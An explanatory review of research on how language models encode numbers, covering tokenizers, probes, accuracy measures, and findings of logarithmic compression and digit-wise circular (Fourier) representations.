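# How language models represent numbers internally, and why the learned encodings are often accurate

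## How a language model reads a number, and how its encoding is tested

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It receives numbers as text, like the words around them, and nothing in the input gives their value. Training still leaves the model with some internal record of each number, which researchers call its encoding or representation. Models get simple sums wrong, and many researchers took these mistakes as a sign that an encoding learned from text is too imprecise to hold an exact quantity. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) set out to challenge this reading in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. The two sides disagree about whether a wrong answer shows that the model encoded its input badly.

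### From text to answer

Before a language model processes a prompt such as "347 + 125 =", a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units the model handles, and replaces each token with its index in a fixed vocabulary. The index has no arithmetical meaning. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists the indices of 9, 10 and 11 in Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, as 24, 605 and 806, which don't show that the three numbers are consecutive.

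The index selects one row of a large table. That row is the token's input embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training and the same wherever the token occurs. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 300 million parameters, 131 million of them in this table. Each embedding has 1,024 entries. Any information in those entries that 347 is odd, or larger than 346, comes from training.

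The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds something to it. For one token position,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + u(ℓ),

where h(0) is the input embedding and u(ℓ) is what layer ℓ adds. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. Part of each addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and part from a feedforward block, which works on one position at a time. The hidden state above 347 can therefore pick up what came before it in the text but nothing that comes after.

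At the last position of the prompt, the model compares the final hidden state with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If the prompt asks for 347 + 125, the token 472 should get the highest probability. If 462 gets it instead, the fault may be in the embedding of either number, the attention that brings the two numbers together, the addition, or the last step from hidden state to token. We can't tell which from the wrong answer alone.

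### Whole numbers and single digits

Tokenizers differ in how they split a number such as 347. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, studied Llama 3 8B, which has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, and Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit and so receives 3, 4 and 7 in turn. Both designs are common. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 among the families with multi-digit tokens, and Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma up to version 3 and Qwen up to version 2.5 among those that split numbers into digits. Not every multi-digit tokenizer covers all the integers below 1,000; Fu and colleagues counted single tokens for only 819 of them in GPT-2.

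Larger tokens shorten sequences, but the model then has to learn how a thousand number symbols relate to one another, as *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out. Numbers with more than three digits still need several tokens. According to *IGC* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so 34712 becomes 347 and 12, and the token 347 stands for 34,700. Singh and Strouse (2024) found in *Tokenization counts* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did arithmetic much better when commas forced the digits to be grouped from the right.

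The choice of tokenizer also limits what a test of input embeddings can show. Llama 3 has a vector for 347, which researchers can examine before any layer has processed it. Mistral has only ten digit vectors, so it doesn't represent 347 as a whole until attention has combined the three digits. A test on Mistral therefore has to use hidden states at the final 7, because those at the 3 and the 4 don't yet include information from the whole number. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used hidden states at the last digit in Llama 2 and Mistral. Levy and Geva also used the last digit, and left the earliest layers out of their averages because combining a number's tokens takes a few layers. Results about embeddings, such as those of Kadlčík and colleagues on Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2, therefore apply to models with whole-number tokens and need further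 tests before they can be extended to other models.

### Reading a vector with a probe

None of the entries in the vector for 347 need be 347. To find out whether the value is in there, researchers train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to read some property out of the vector. The plainest kind is linear. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and gives the total as its guess at the integer:

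guess = a · x + b.

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights **a** and the constant b so that the guesses are close to the true values on a set of training numbers. Fitting does not change the language model.

A probe's success on its training numbers proves very little. A linear probe for vectors of 1,024 entries has more adjustable weights than there are integers from 0 to 999, so in general it can fit all of them exactly, even if their values are assigned at random. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses nothing about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The remedy is to test the probe on integers left out of training, which it can get right only if it has found a pattern that runs through the vectors. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang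 and colleagues (2019) trained on a random 80% of the integers in a range, tested on the other 20%, and repeated this over five shuffles.

Embeddings make the test stricter, because each model has exactly one vector per integer. An ordinary classifier keeps a separate set of weights for each possible answer. If 347 is in the test set, the weights for the answer "347" never receive a training example. Kadlčík and colleagues therefore needed probes that arrange the possible answers by a rule fixed in advance, so that the positions of the other answers determine the position of 347. Their sinusoidal probe lays the answers out as waves. They divided the integers into 20 parts and tested on each part in turn, and the probe had to choose among all the integers, including those it had trained on.

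Researchers also test the probe on labels it should fail to predict. Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random label and trained the same probe to predict it. When the task was to name a word's part of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% with the true labels and 71.2% with the random ones. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have reached most of its result by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it as the way to judge a probe.

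The control works differently for integers. In the grammatical task, the same words appear in training and testing, so memorizing them helps. Memorizing doesn't help with a held-out integer, so a probe trained on random material should score at chance. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this by replacing the embeddings with random vectors and, separately, by shuffling the real embeddings among the integers, which keeps the vectors but removes the link between vector and value. Accuracy was 0 both times, so the probe's success on the original embeddings cannot come from its own capacity or from a leak between training and test sets.

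These controls do not show that training on text produced the pattern. Wallace and colleagues found that an untrained network that reads numbers character by character did surprisingly well, presumably because the spelling of a number already gives its digits. This matters most for models that split numbers into digits. When a model reads a whole number as one token, the input does not include the spelling, so the model must have learned any relation between the token's embedding and the number's value.

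### Why a failed probe proves less than a successful one

If a probe correctly identifies integers it wasn't trained on, the model's encoding contains the information needed to identify them. A better probe might recover more, so Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, treat their best probe's accuracy as a lower bound on the accuracy of the encoding. If a probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be in a form that the probe cannot decode.

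Suppose, for example, that a model stored 347 as three dials, each with ten positions around a circle, pointing at 3, 4 and 7. The record would be exact, but a linear probe fitted to the horizontal and vertical positions of the three pointers would estimate the value poorly. On each dial 9 sits next to 0, and no weighted sum of a pointer's two coordinates can rise steadily from 0 to 9 and then drop back. Over all the integers from 0 to 999, the best such probe is typically off by about 175. Anyone who looked only at that error would wrongly conclude that the model stored numbers imprecisely.

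Levy and Geva fitted probes to Llama 3 8B's hidden states for numbers below about 2,000. A probe that decoded the whole value as a position on one circle was right less than 1% of the time, but probes that used a separate circle for each decimal digit got every digit right in 91% of cases.

### Four measures of accuracy

Studies of number encodings report their results in four ways, and a high score on one is compatible with a very low score on another. Three of them apply to a single guess:

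| Guess for 347 | Relative error | Exactly right? | Last digit right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 | 0% | yes | yes |
| 349 | 0.6% | no | no |
| 357 | 2.9% | no | yes |
| 847 | 144% | no | yes |

**Relative error** is the size of the error divided by the true value. Zhu and colleagues count a guess as approximately right if its relative error is less than 1%. If the true value is 347, any integer from 344 to 350 counts, while a guess at a ten-digit number can be off by ten million and still count.

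**Exact decoding accuracy** is the share of unseen numbers for which the probe outputs the correct integer. A decimal output counts as correct if it rounds to that integer. This measure matters for arithmetic because an error of even one in either operand of 349 + 125 changes the sum.

**Accuracy on a residue** is the share of correct guesses at a number's remainder after division by some number T. With T = 10, the residue of 347 is its last digit, 7. With T = 2, it is 1, because 347 is odd. Knowing the last digit still leaves a hundred candidates below 1,000. Chance accuracy depends on T, since a random guess is right half the time for odd or even and one time in ten for the last digit. Fu and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's kappa, (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T), which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 55% gives a kappa of 0.1 for odd or even and 0.5 for the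 last digit.

**R²** scores a whole set of guesses. It is 1 minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared distances of the true values from their mean. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time. An R² of 0.95 can still leave large errors. The integers from 0 to 999 have a variance of about 83,333, and an R² of 0.95 leaves 5% of it, or 4,167, unexplained. The typical error is the square root of 4,167, or about 65. Rounding gives the right integer only when the error is below one half, which happens about six times in a thousand if the errors follow a bell curve of that width. For rounding to succeed 95% of the time, R² would have to be about 0.9999992.

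Wallace and colleagues scored their number-decoding probes by this typical error, which tends to grow as the range of numbers widens. A linear probe was competitive on integers from 0 to 99 but did worse on 0 to 999, especially with the embeddings of BERT, an early language model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the embeddings capture magnitude, which is a weaker claim than saying a probe can identify the exact integer.

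R² can overstate a probe's accuracy even more when the numbers span many sizes. Zhu and colleagues used numbers of two to ten digits, with equally many of each length, and had their probes predict the logarithm. R² was very high at every layer, yet fewer than half of the predictions fell within 1% of the true value. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, a probe that used only the number of digits would already reach an R² of about 0.99.

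### Information present and information used

A probe shows what information can be extracted from a vector, but the model's later layers may not use that information. Researchers test whether they do with a causal intervention, in which they change a hidden state and check whether the output changes as predicted.

Zhu and colleagues trained probes on Mistral 7B with four-digit sums, and the probes could read the value of an input number at every later position in the prompt, including at ordinary words. They then ran the model on a second prompt with 9999 in place of the first number, and copied hidden states from that run into the original run, one position at a time. Copying the states at ordinary words had almost no effect on the answer, so the model did not depend on the value there, even though the probes could read it. The exception was the last position of the prompt, where the model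 seems to keep its result.

The model correctly answered 6912 for 5678 + 1234. At the third digit of 5678, its hidden state encodes the number read so far, 567. This state was then replaced with the state from the third digit of 9999, which encodes 999. If the model used that running value to add, the sum should have changed by thousands. The answer changed only to 6932, the correct sum for 5698 + 1234, as though the model had taken a single digit from that position.

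A correct reading by a probe shows that the input was encoded well. If a probe recovers 347 and 125 exactly from their embeddings and the model still gives their sum as 462 instead of 472, imprecise embeddings are a poor explanation for the mistake. A correct reading does not guarantee that the model uses this information to add, and researchers have tested separately since 2024 whether it does.

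## 2018 to 2024: the belief that number encodings are only rough

The belief began with a problem in how language models handled vocabulary. In 2018, they typically chose each next word from a fixed list that held common numerals alongside ordinary words. Spithourakis and Riedel (2018), in *Numeracy for Language Models*, pointed out that these models replaced every numeral missing from the list with the same "unknown" symbol, and that nothing in their design reflected the fact that 1.75 metres and 1.76 metres are almost the same height.

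"Numeracy for Language Models" (2018) trained small recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, on scientific papers and on patient records from the London Chest Hospital. In the hospital records, numerals made up 4.3% of all words but more than 40% of the distinct words, so a list of the 1,000 most frequent words left out many numerals.

Spithourakis and Riedel scored the models by perplexity, the number of sides on a fair die that would be as hard to predict as the next word. A standard model had a perplexity of 12 on the hospital numerals, but only because "unknown" counted as the right answer for every numeral outside the list. When they spread the probability of "unknown" evenly over the numerals it stood for, the perplexity rose to 58,444. A model that handled numerals separately from words scored 496, and one that placed its predictions on a continuous number line scored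 226.

These figures measure how well a model predicts a numeral, and the improvements came from changing how the model produces its output. They don't show how precisely an embedding encodes a number that the model reads.

### 2019: magnitude in word embeddings

The first direct tests of embeddings gave a more favourable result. Wallace and colleagues began by asking why NAQANet, a question-answering model, was good at comparing numbers. They ran it on DROP, a set of questions about short passages, such as "How long was the longest field goal?" for a football report. NAQANet scored 49 out of 100 overall but 89 on questions about which of two things was larger. It had no component for representing or comparing magnitudes, so the information about their size had to come from its embeddings.

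They then tested embeddings separately on three tasks. In the list-maximum task, a network took the embeddings of five numbers as input and picked the largest. In the decoding task, a probe estimated a number's value from its embedding. In the addition task, a probe estimated the sum of two numbers from their embeddings, without receiving the two values as labels.

The comparison covered four widely used kinds of embedding. Word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. ELMo builds its vectors from characters, and BERT builds them from pieces of words. For unseen integers between 0 and 999, the results were:

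| Input to the probe | List maximum, accuracy | Decoding, typical error | Addition, typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 23% | 292.9 | 410.3 |
| word2vec | 78% | 18.8 | 21.2 |
| GloVe | 78% | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| ELMo | 88% | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| BERT | 62% | 29.0 | 67.8 |
| The number's own logarithm | 88% | 11.2 | 16.0 |
| Character network trained on the task | 93% | 4.9 | 7.8 |

All four did far better than random vectors. Wallace and colleagues wrote of a "surprising degree of numeracy" and concluded that GloVe and word2vec encode magnitude accurately up to 1,000, so the belief that number encodings are only rough was never unanimous.

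The same table could also support the belief that number encodings are only rough. GloVe's typical error of 13.8 is small on a range of a thousand, but if the errors follow a bell curve, rounding the decoded value gives the right integer only about 3 times in 100. The table's decoding errors come from a three-layer probe, and a linear probe had larger typical errors of 23 for GloVe and 64 for BERT. On the range from 0 to 9,999, the three-layer probe's error for BERT grew to 432.

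One result in the experiment suggests that the embeddings held more than these errors imply. When the probe was given the number's own logarithm, which determines the value completely, it still missed by 11 on average. On the range up to 9,999 it missed by 276, which is worse than with GloVe. Wallace and colleagues found this surprising and reported trouble training the probes on large ranges. Since the probe missed even when its input was exact, its error of 14 with GloVe is weak evidence that GloVe is inexact.

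The other is how they built the lists of five. They drew the numbers from a narrow bell curve, with a variance of 10 for this range, and rounded each to the nearest number available, so the five usually lay within about ten of one another. Picking the largest number from such a list 78% of the time suggests that the encodings contain more precise information about order than a typical error of 14 would indicate.

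The probes did poorly outside the range they had trained on. After training on lists of numbers up to 150, the network picked the largest number in lists drawn from 151 to 160 19% of the time with GloVe and 35% with BERT, where chance is 20%. Wallace and colleagues noted that earlier work had found the same weakness in neural networks and attributed it to the networks themselves, so these results don't show that the embeddings of larger numbers are poor.

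### 2024: a probe for the logarithm

Zhu and colleagues took the question to large language models, with 9,000 addition problems and hidden states from two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. At each layer they chose the weights **w** and the constant b that minimize

Σ (log₂ x − **w** · **h** − b)² + 0.1 |**w**|²,

where x is the number, **h** is the hidden state, and the last term discourages large weights. They used the logarithm because their numbers ran from 10 to almost ten billion, and a regression on the raw values could give erratic results.

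The probe's estimates could correlate closely with the true logarithms and still miss the number by more than 1% over half the time, because a small error in a logarithm becomes a large error in the integer. An error of e in log₂ x multiplies the estimate of x by 2^e. If e is 0.033, the estimate is 2.3% too high, since 2^0.033 is about 1.023. The probe would then give 716 for 700, and for 7 million it would be off by about 160,000. Yet the logarithms of these numbers run from about 3.3 to 33.2, so an error of 0.033 is only about one part in 900 of that range, and a probe that was typically this far off would have an R² above 0.9999.

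To round correctly to 700, the probe would need an error below about 0.001 in the logarithm, and to round correctly to 7 million, an error below one ten-millionth. Errors a thousand times larger than the second limit would hardly affect the sum that Zhu and colleagues minimized, so their fitting method did little to make the probe accurate to the exact integer.

They offered two explanations for why the probes recovered exact values poorly. The models might use a non-linear encoding that a linear probe can't read, or the encoding might be imprecise. To test for non-linearity, they trained a probe with an extra layer of 256 units. It didn't clearly outperform the linear one, so they concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so. This made imprecision look like the better explanation. However, they had tested only one kind of non-linear probe, and it was also trained to predict the logarithm.

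The errors also changed with depth. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the guesses for numbers of equal length varied little with their true values, as if the probe could detect little more than the number of digits. At layer 10 the guesses were close to the true values, and at layer 30 they were noisy again. Zhu and colleagues conjectured that a model first estimates a number from its length and then refines the estimate, losing some precision in the process.

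### Pushing the answer up

Zhu and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B uses the direction the probe had found by changing the model's hidden states while it answered four-digit addition problems. They scaled the weights of a probe for the model's own answer to a vector **d** of length 1, then added 2**d** to the hidden state in six consecutive layers. If the model uses this direction to determine magnitude, its answer should increase.

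The effect depended on which layers were changed. In layers 14 to 19, the change produced a larger answer in 73% of cases, far more often than a control that scaled up the hidden state without changing its direction. For 2936 + 3519, the model's answer went from the correct 6455 to 12515. The same change in layers 0 to 5 produced meaningless text, and in layers 25 to 30 it left the answer at 6455. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the middle layers do the arithmetic and the last ones convert the result into tokens.

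This is good evidence that magnitude along the probe's direction affects the answer. The experiment did not test precision, however, because any larger number counted as a success. Intervening to make the model answer exactly 6456 would have been a much harder test.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless linked precision to arithmetic, writing that the loss of encoded values would "inevitably bring errors to subsequent computation", especially for large numbers. Some of their measurements fitted this claim. Addition accuracy fell sharply at six digits, most of all in Llama 2, and probes for the running value of an eight-digit number became less accurate with each additional digit. Mistral did better in both tests.

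That is a correlation across three models, and longer numbers are also harder for other reasons, such as the number of tokens the model must combine. The paper's own experiment with 5678 + 1234 also counts against the link, since the model seemed to use single digits rather than the running value. If so, imprecision in the running value couldn't have caused errors in the sum.

### Compression as in human perception

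People tell 10 from 20 more easily than 110 from 120. Psychologists describe this with a roughly logarithmic mental number line, on which large numbers crowd together. In *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025), AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues looked for the same crowding in language models. Each prompt gave a few examples of a number followed by an equals sign and the same number, then ended with a new number and an equals sign. They used numbers clustered around the powers of ten and recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign.

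They used two methods to reduce each hidden state to a position on a line. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS), a kind of linear probe, uses the true values to choose the direction.

For each line they computed a rank correlation and a scaling rate β. The rank correlation is 1 if the numbers are in perfect order. β is the factor by which the distance between neighbouring powers of ten changes from one step to the next. On an ordinary ruler, the step from 100 to 1,000 is ten times as long as the step from 10 to 100, so β is 10. On a logarithmic line, all the steps are equal and β is 1. If β is below 1, the steps shrink as the numbers get larger.

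| Model | Rank correlation (PCA) | β (PCA) | β (PLS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

PCA placed the numbers almost in order along a line in five of the six models, with spacing that was close to logarithmic or even more compressed. In the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, the main direction hardly followed numerical order. With PLS, the compression was weaker in every model and disappeared in Mistral. AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that PLS distorts the spacing because it fits the line to the true values, while PCA leaves the spacing as it is.

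A control experiment complicates the comparison with human perception. AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced the numbers with random letter strings of the same length in tokens. In Pythia, the strings also fell into order by length, with a rank correlation of 0.89 and a β of 0.53, almost the same as for numbers. The letters' main direction explained only about half as much of the variance as the numbers' did, so numbers do lie closer to a single line. But larger powers of ten are also longer, so some of the compressed line may reflect length.

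In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared the distances between whole hidden states instead of choosing a single line. He used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in a Llama 3 and a Mistral model. In all 16 of the later layers he tested, differences between the numbers' logarithms predicted the distances better than differences between the numbers themselves. At the best layers of the Llama model, the logarithmic fit had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear fit.

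Cacioli presents this as a way to reconcile AlQuabeh and colleagues with Zhu and colleagues, since a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches and a linear probe can fit it there. The disagreement was smaller than it looks because Zhu's probes, though linear in the hidden state, predicted the logarithm of the number.

Compression is evidence for rough encodings only if the model has no other way to tell apart the numbers that crowd together on the compressed line. In AlQuabeh's models, the main direction accounted for 31% to 60% of the variance, and the remaining variance could hold information that separates 699 from 700.

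Cacioli's design would have missed such information if it came in repeating waves. He planned to search for waves only if the smooth curves fitted with an R² below 0.20, and the R² never fell below 0.68. Also, every number above 10 in his set except 15 ended in 0, so a wave that repeats every ten integers would have had the same value at nearly all of them.

### High R² and unexplained variance

Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) based the conclusion in their title, *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*, on two measurements. Linear models reconstructed numbers from embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95, but principal components explained less than 40% of the variance in the embeddings. Davies and colleagues interpret the rest of the variance as noise. Results also got worse when numbers had more decimal places and when positive and negative numbers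 were mixed.

The embedding models in the longer workshop paper, *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (2026), come from OpenAI, Google Gemini and Voyage AI. These models turn a whole text into one vector, for uses such as search, so their embeddings differ from the input embeddings of single tokens. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found that embedding models built on large language models averaged only 56% accuracy in tests of numerical detail. It suggests that their training focuses on the meaning of sentences and paragraphs and neglects the numbers in them. The language model that an embedding model is built on does not necessarily have the same weakness.

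Calling the unexplained variance noise is also an interpretation. In the earlier example, three dials store a number exactly, and their pointers have six coordinates in all. Over the integers from 0 to 999, these coordinates vary equally and are uncorrelated, so each principal component explains a sixth of the variance. Two components therefore leave two thirds of the variance unexplained, even though the encoding contains no noise.

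The decline with more decimal places is stronger evidence of a real limit. Extra decimals leave the numbers in the same order on the number line, so an embedding that followed their values smoothly should not get worse.

### The case for unordered embeddings

By the end of 2024 there was a reasonable case that models encode numbers only roughly. A model has to learn the order of numbers from text, where long numbers are rare. Probes recovered magnitude but seldom the exact integer, a more flexible probe did no better, and models failed at long sums in roughly the same range where probes lost accuracy. But the idea that poor encodings caused the failed sums was an inference from these measurements. Nobody had tested it by checking whether the models encoded the inputs of those sums correctly.

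Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023) proposed in *xVal* to replace all number tokens with a single one and multiply its embedding by the number's value, so that nearby numbers get nearby vectors by construction. They trained models from scratch on temperature records and simulated planetary orbits, using this method for some models and ordinary number tokens for others.

In one test, the models had to infer the size of a planet's orbit. The training values were either 1 or greater than 1.16, and the test values fell in the gap. The models with ordinary number tokens had at least 25 times the squared error of the xVal model. Of the models with ordinary tokens, only the one that split numbers into single digits ever predicted an orbit size it had not seen in training.

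This measures a failure to interpolate. Golkar and colleagues considered whether the failure arises in the embeddings or in the last step, when the model picks the single token with the highest score. They noted that learned number embeddings form "continuous-looking structures", which suggested that the last step was the cause. But the scores didn't vary smoothly even before the model picked a token. The researchers expected the cause to be a combination of separate number tokens and a training objective that treats every wrong number as equally wrong, however close it is to the right one.

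*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, August 2026), a survey, makes a firmer claim. It lists "embedding space discontinuity" among the root causes of poor numeracy and cites xVal as the evidence. According to the survey, xVal's PCA of standard number embeddings showed that successive integers do not form an ordered sequence. But the xVal paper describes continuous-looking structures, which doesn't fit well with this reading. Its models were also trained from scratch on scientific data, so they aren't representative of large language models in general.

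Embeddings can still vary continuously even if successive integers fall out of order along a principal component. For example, points that move steadily around a circle go back and forth when projected onto a line. In some models, the numbers are mostly in order even along a line. *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) applied PCA to the input embeddings of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The numbers from zero to twenty increased along the same direction whether written as digits or as words, although those above ten were closer together, and zero and twenty were out of place.

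Ni also argues that the embedding layer has no built-in tendency to place 10 before 11, which is correct but describes the model before training. For trained models, Ni reviews two probing papers from 2023 and concludes that the geometry of numbers is noisy. Kadlčík and colleagues had recovered exact integers from input embeddings more than a year before Ni's survey appeared.

Ni's remaining evidence for poor representation is wrong answers, mainly that some models answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Ni classes this as a failure to map a numeral to its value, and attributes it to the way tokenizers split the two decimals, so that the model compares 11 with 9 after the decimal point. If this explanation is right, the model mishandles place value, but the error depends on it ordering 9 and 11 correctly.

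## 2023 to early 2025: repeating waves found in number encodings

Most probes used up to 2024 looked for a number's size along a line. In 2022, Liu and colleagues had already found that small networks that learned to solve unseen modular addition problems placed the numbers on circles. In modular addition, a sum that reaches a fixed number P starts again from zero, as the hours do on a clock. With P = 113, the answer to 100 + 20 is 7.

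### Circles in modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network uses its circles to add. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Each number from 0 to 112 had its own token, and the training data covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model memorized the training pairs early on. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100%, so by then it had a method that worked on unseen pairs.

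To find the method, the researchers put the embeddings in numerical order and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves and measures the strength of each one. Only six frequencies had any appreciable strength, and the later parts of the model made significant use of five of them. A wave of frequency k completes k turns over 113 numbers. It places the number a on a circle at the point

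(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113.

One of the five frequencies is k = 14, so its pattern repeats about every 8.07 numbers.

On a circle like this, adding b to a means turning the pointer for a by the angle of b. The model does so with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

A sum above 112 needs no special treatment, because 113 steps bring the pointer back to where it started. The model then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos w(a + b − c), which is 1 when c is correct. One circle isn't enough to pick out the answer. With k = 14, a candidate too large by 8 still gets 0.998, since eight steps are almost one full turn. If the five cosines are added with equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and the candidate off by 8 scores only 1.4.

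When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the model, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the others made it slightly better.

Later papers call this method the Clock. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), a change of training settings can lead such networks to learn a qualitatively different mechanism. Researchers can also miss a circular layout by looking for the wrong waves. Earlier analyses of networks trained on modular multiplication found strength at all frequencies and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a Fourier transform that suits addition. When the numbers are instead arranged as powers of a fixed base, so that multiplying them means adding exponents, a few frequencies again account for the embeddings.

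### Spikes in the embeddings of pretrained models

Circles suit modular addition because the numbers in that task wrap around, but ordinary integers don't, so these results left open whether a model trained on text would also place integers on circles. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found an early sign that it might. The attention components that turn an item into the next one in its series, such as Monday into Tuesday, were found to use features that repeat every ten numbers.

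In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, which has a single token for every integer from 0 to 520. They took one entry of the embedding and listed its value for each of these integers. A Fourier transform of this list gives the strength of waves with periods of 520, 260, 173.3 and so on down to 2. They repeated this for every entry and combined the results into one strength per period.

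The embeddings had spikes in strength at periods of 10, 5, 2.5 and 2. If they contained only a smooth record of magnitude, nearly all the strength would be in the long periods. The embeddings of other pretrained models had similar spikes.

These periods are 10 divided by 1, 2, 4 and 5. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it can be written as a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. The spikes therefore show that part of the embedding depends on the last digit. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on multiplication, the missing period, 3.3, appeared in the outputs of its layers.

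A few of these waves are enough to identify a digit. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a model trained to multiply, in which the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits are at one end and the odd digits at the other, and a wave of period 5 determines which corner of that end a digit occupies. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

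A spike measures a wave's average strength but not how reliably the wave separates one digit from another. Fu and colleagues found in 2026 that models can have the spikes even when a linear classifier can't distinguish the residues.

Zhou and colleagues also found waves in the scores that GPT-2-XL gives to possible answers. They had fine-tuned the model on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it then answered with 99.74% accuracy. For 15 + 93, waves with long periods raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Waves with short periods raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by the period, such as all the even numbers for a period of 2. The five strongest waves added together had their highest peak at 108.

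The researchers then kept only one wave at a time in the outputs of the layers. With only the period-2 wave, the model's answer was correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, the answer was wrong more than 96% of the time, but the guesses formed a bell curve around the correct one. Long waves thus gave the answer's approximate size, and short waves gave its remainder when divided by the period.

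### Mistakes in a single digit

If a model computes a number's size and its last digit separately, it can get one wrong and the other right. Zhou and colleagues found many such mistakes in models that they only prompted. When GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gave a wrong sum, it was off by a multiple of ten 93% of the time. The figure was 73% for Phi-2, 87% for PaLM-2 and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on nothing but addition, its embeddings had no spikes and its answers were never off by more than two. The errors are the only evidence for the closed models, and they are consistent with the wave account but don't prove it.

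Levy and Geva began with addition errors in Llama 3 8B. For example, the sum of 132, 238, 324 and 139 is 833, and a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last.

They argue that if a model represented numbers as quantities and added them, its wrong answers would cluster around the correct value. Llama 3 also produces any answer below 1,000 as one token, so writing digits one at a time can't explain its wrong digits. However, errors in the answer could come from the addition or from the choice of token, so by themselves they are weak evidence of how the model encodes the numbers it reads.

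In a second test, which involved no addition, Levy and Geva asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit. The error rate was 6% when the units digit differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If the model compared positions on a number line, it should have made far fewer errors on pairs like 121 and 821 than on pairs like 121 and 122.

### One circle for each decimal digit

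These errors led Levy and Geva to look for the digits in the hidden states. Their probe for a digit d is a matrix **P** with two rows, which turns a hidden state **h** into a point in the plane. They chose **P** to minimize

Σ |**P** **h** − (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))|²

over 1,800 numbers below about 2,000, then tested it on the remaining 200. The angle of the point gives the digit, and a separate probe for each decimal place gives the whole number.

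Their accuracy of 91% in Llama 3 8B is an average over layers. In Mistral 7B, which processes a number one digit at a time, the average was 92%, and the probes at the best layer got all 200 test numbers right. The researchers also wrote the numbers in bases from 2 to 14 and trained probes for those digits. Outside base 10, accuracy was mostly below 20%, though base 5 was higher but still well below base 10. If the probes could extract anything from a hidden state, they would have worked in every base.

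The probe is a linear function of the hidden state, like the one Zhu and colleagues used for magnitude, but it predicts a digit's position on a circle instead of the number's logarithm.

A probe could be accurate even if the digits aren't arranged in a circle, since the training numbers contained each digit many times and a probe with another layout might also learn to recognize them. Linear probes without the circle showed similar trends but predicted values less well. Averaging the hidden states of all numbers with the same tens digit gives more direct evidence of a circle. In layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, the ten averages form a circular pattern when projected onto their two main directions.

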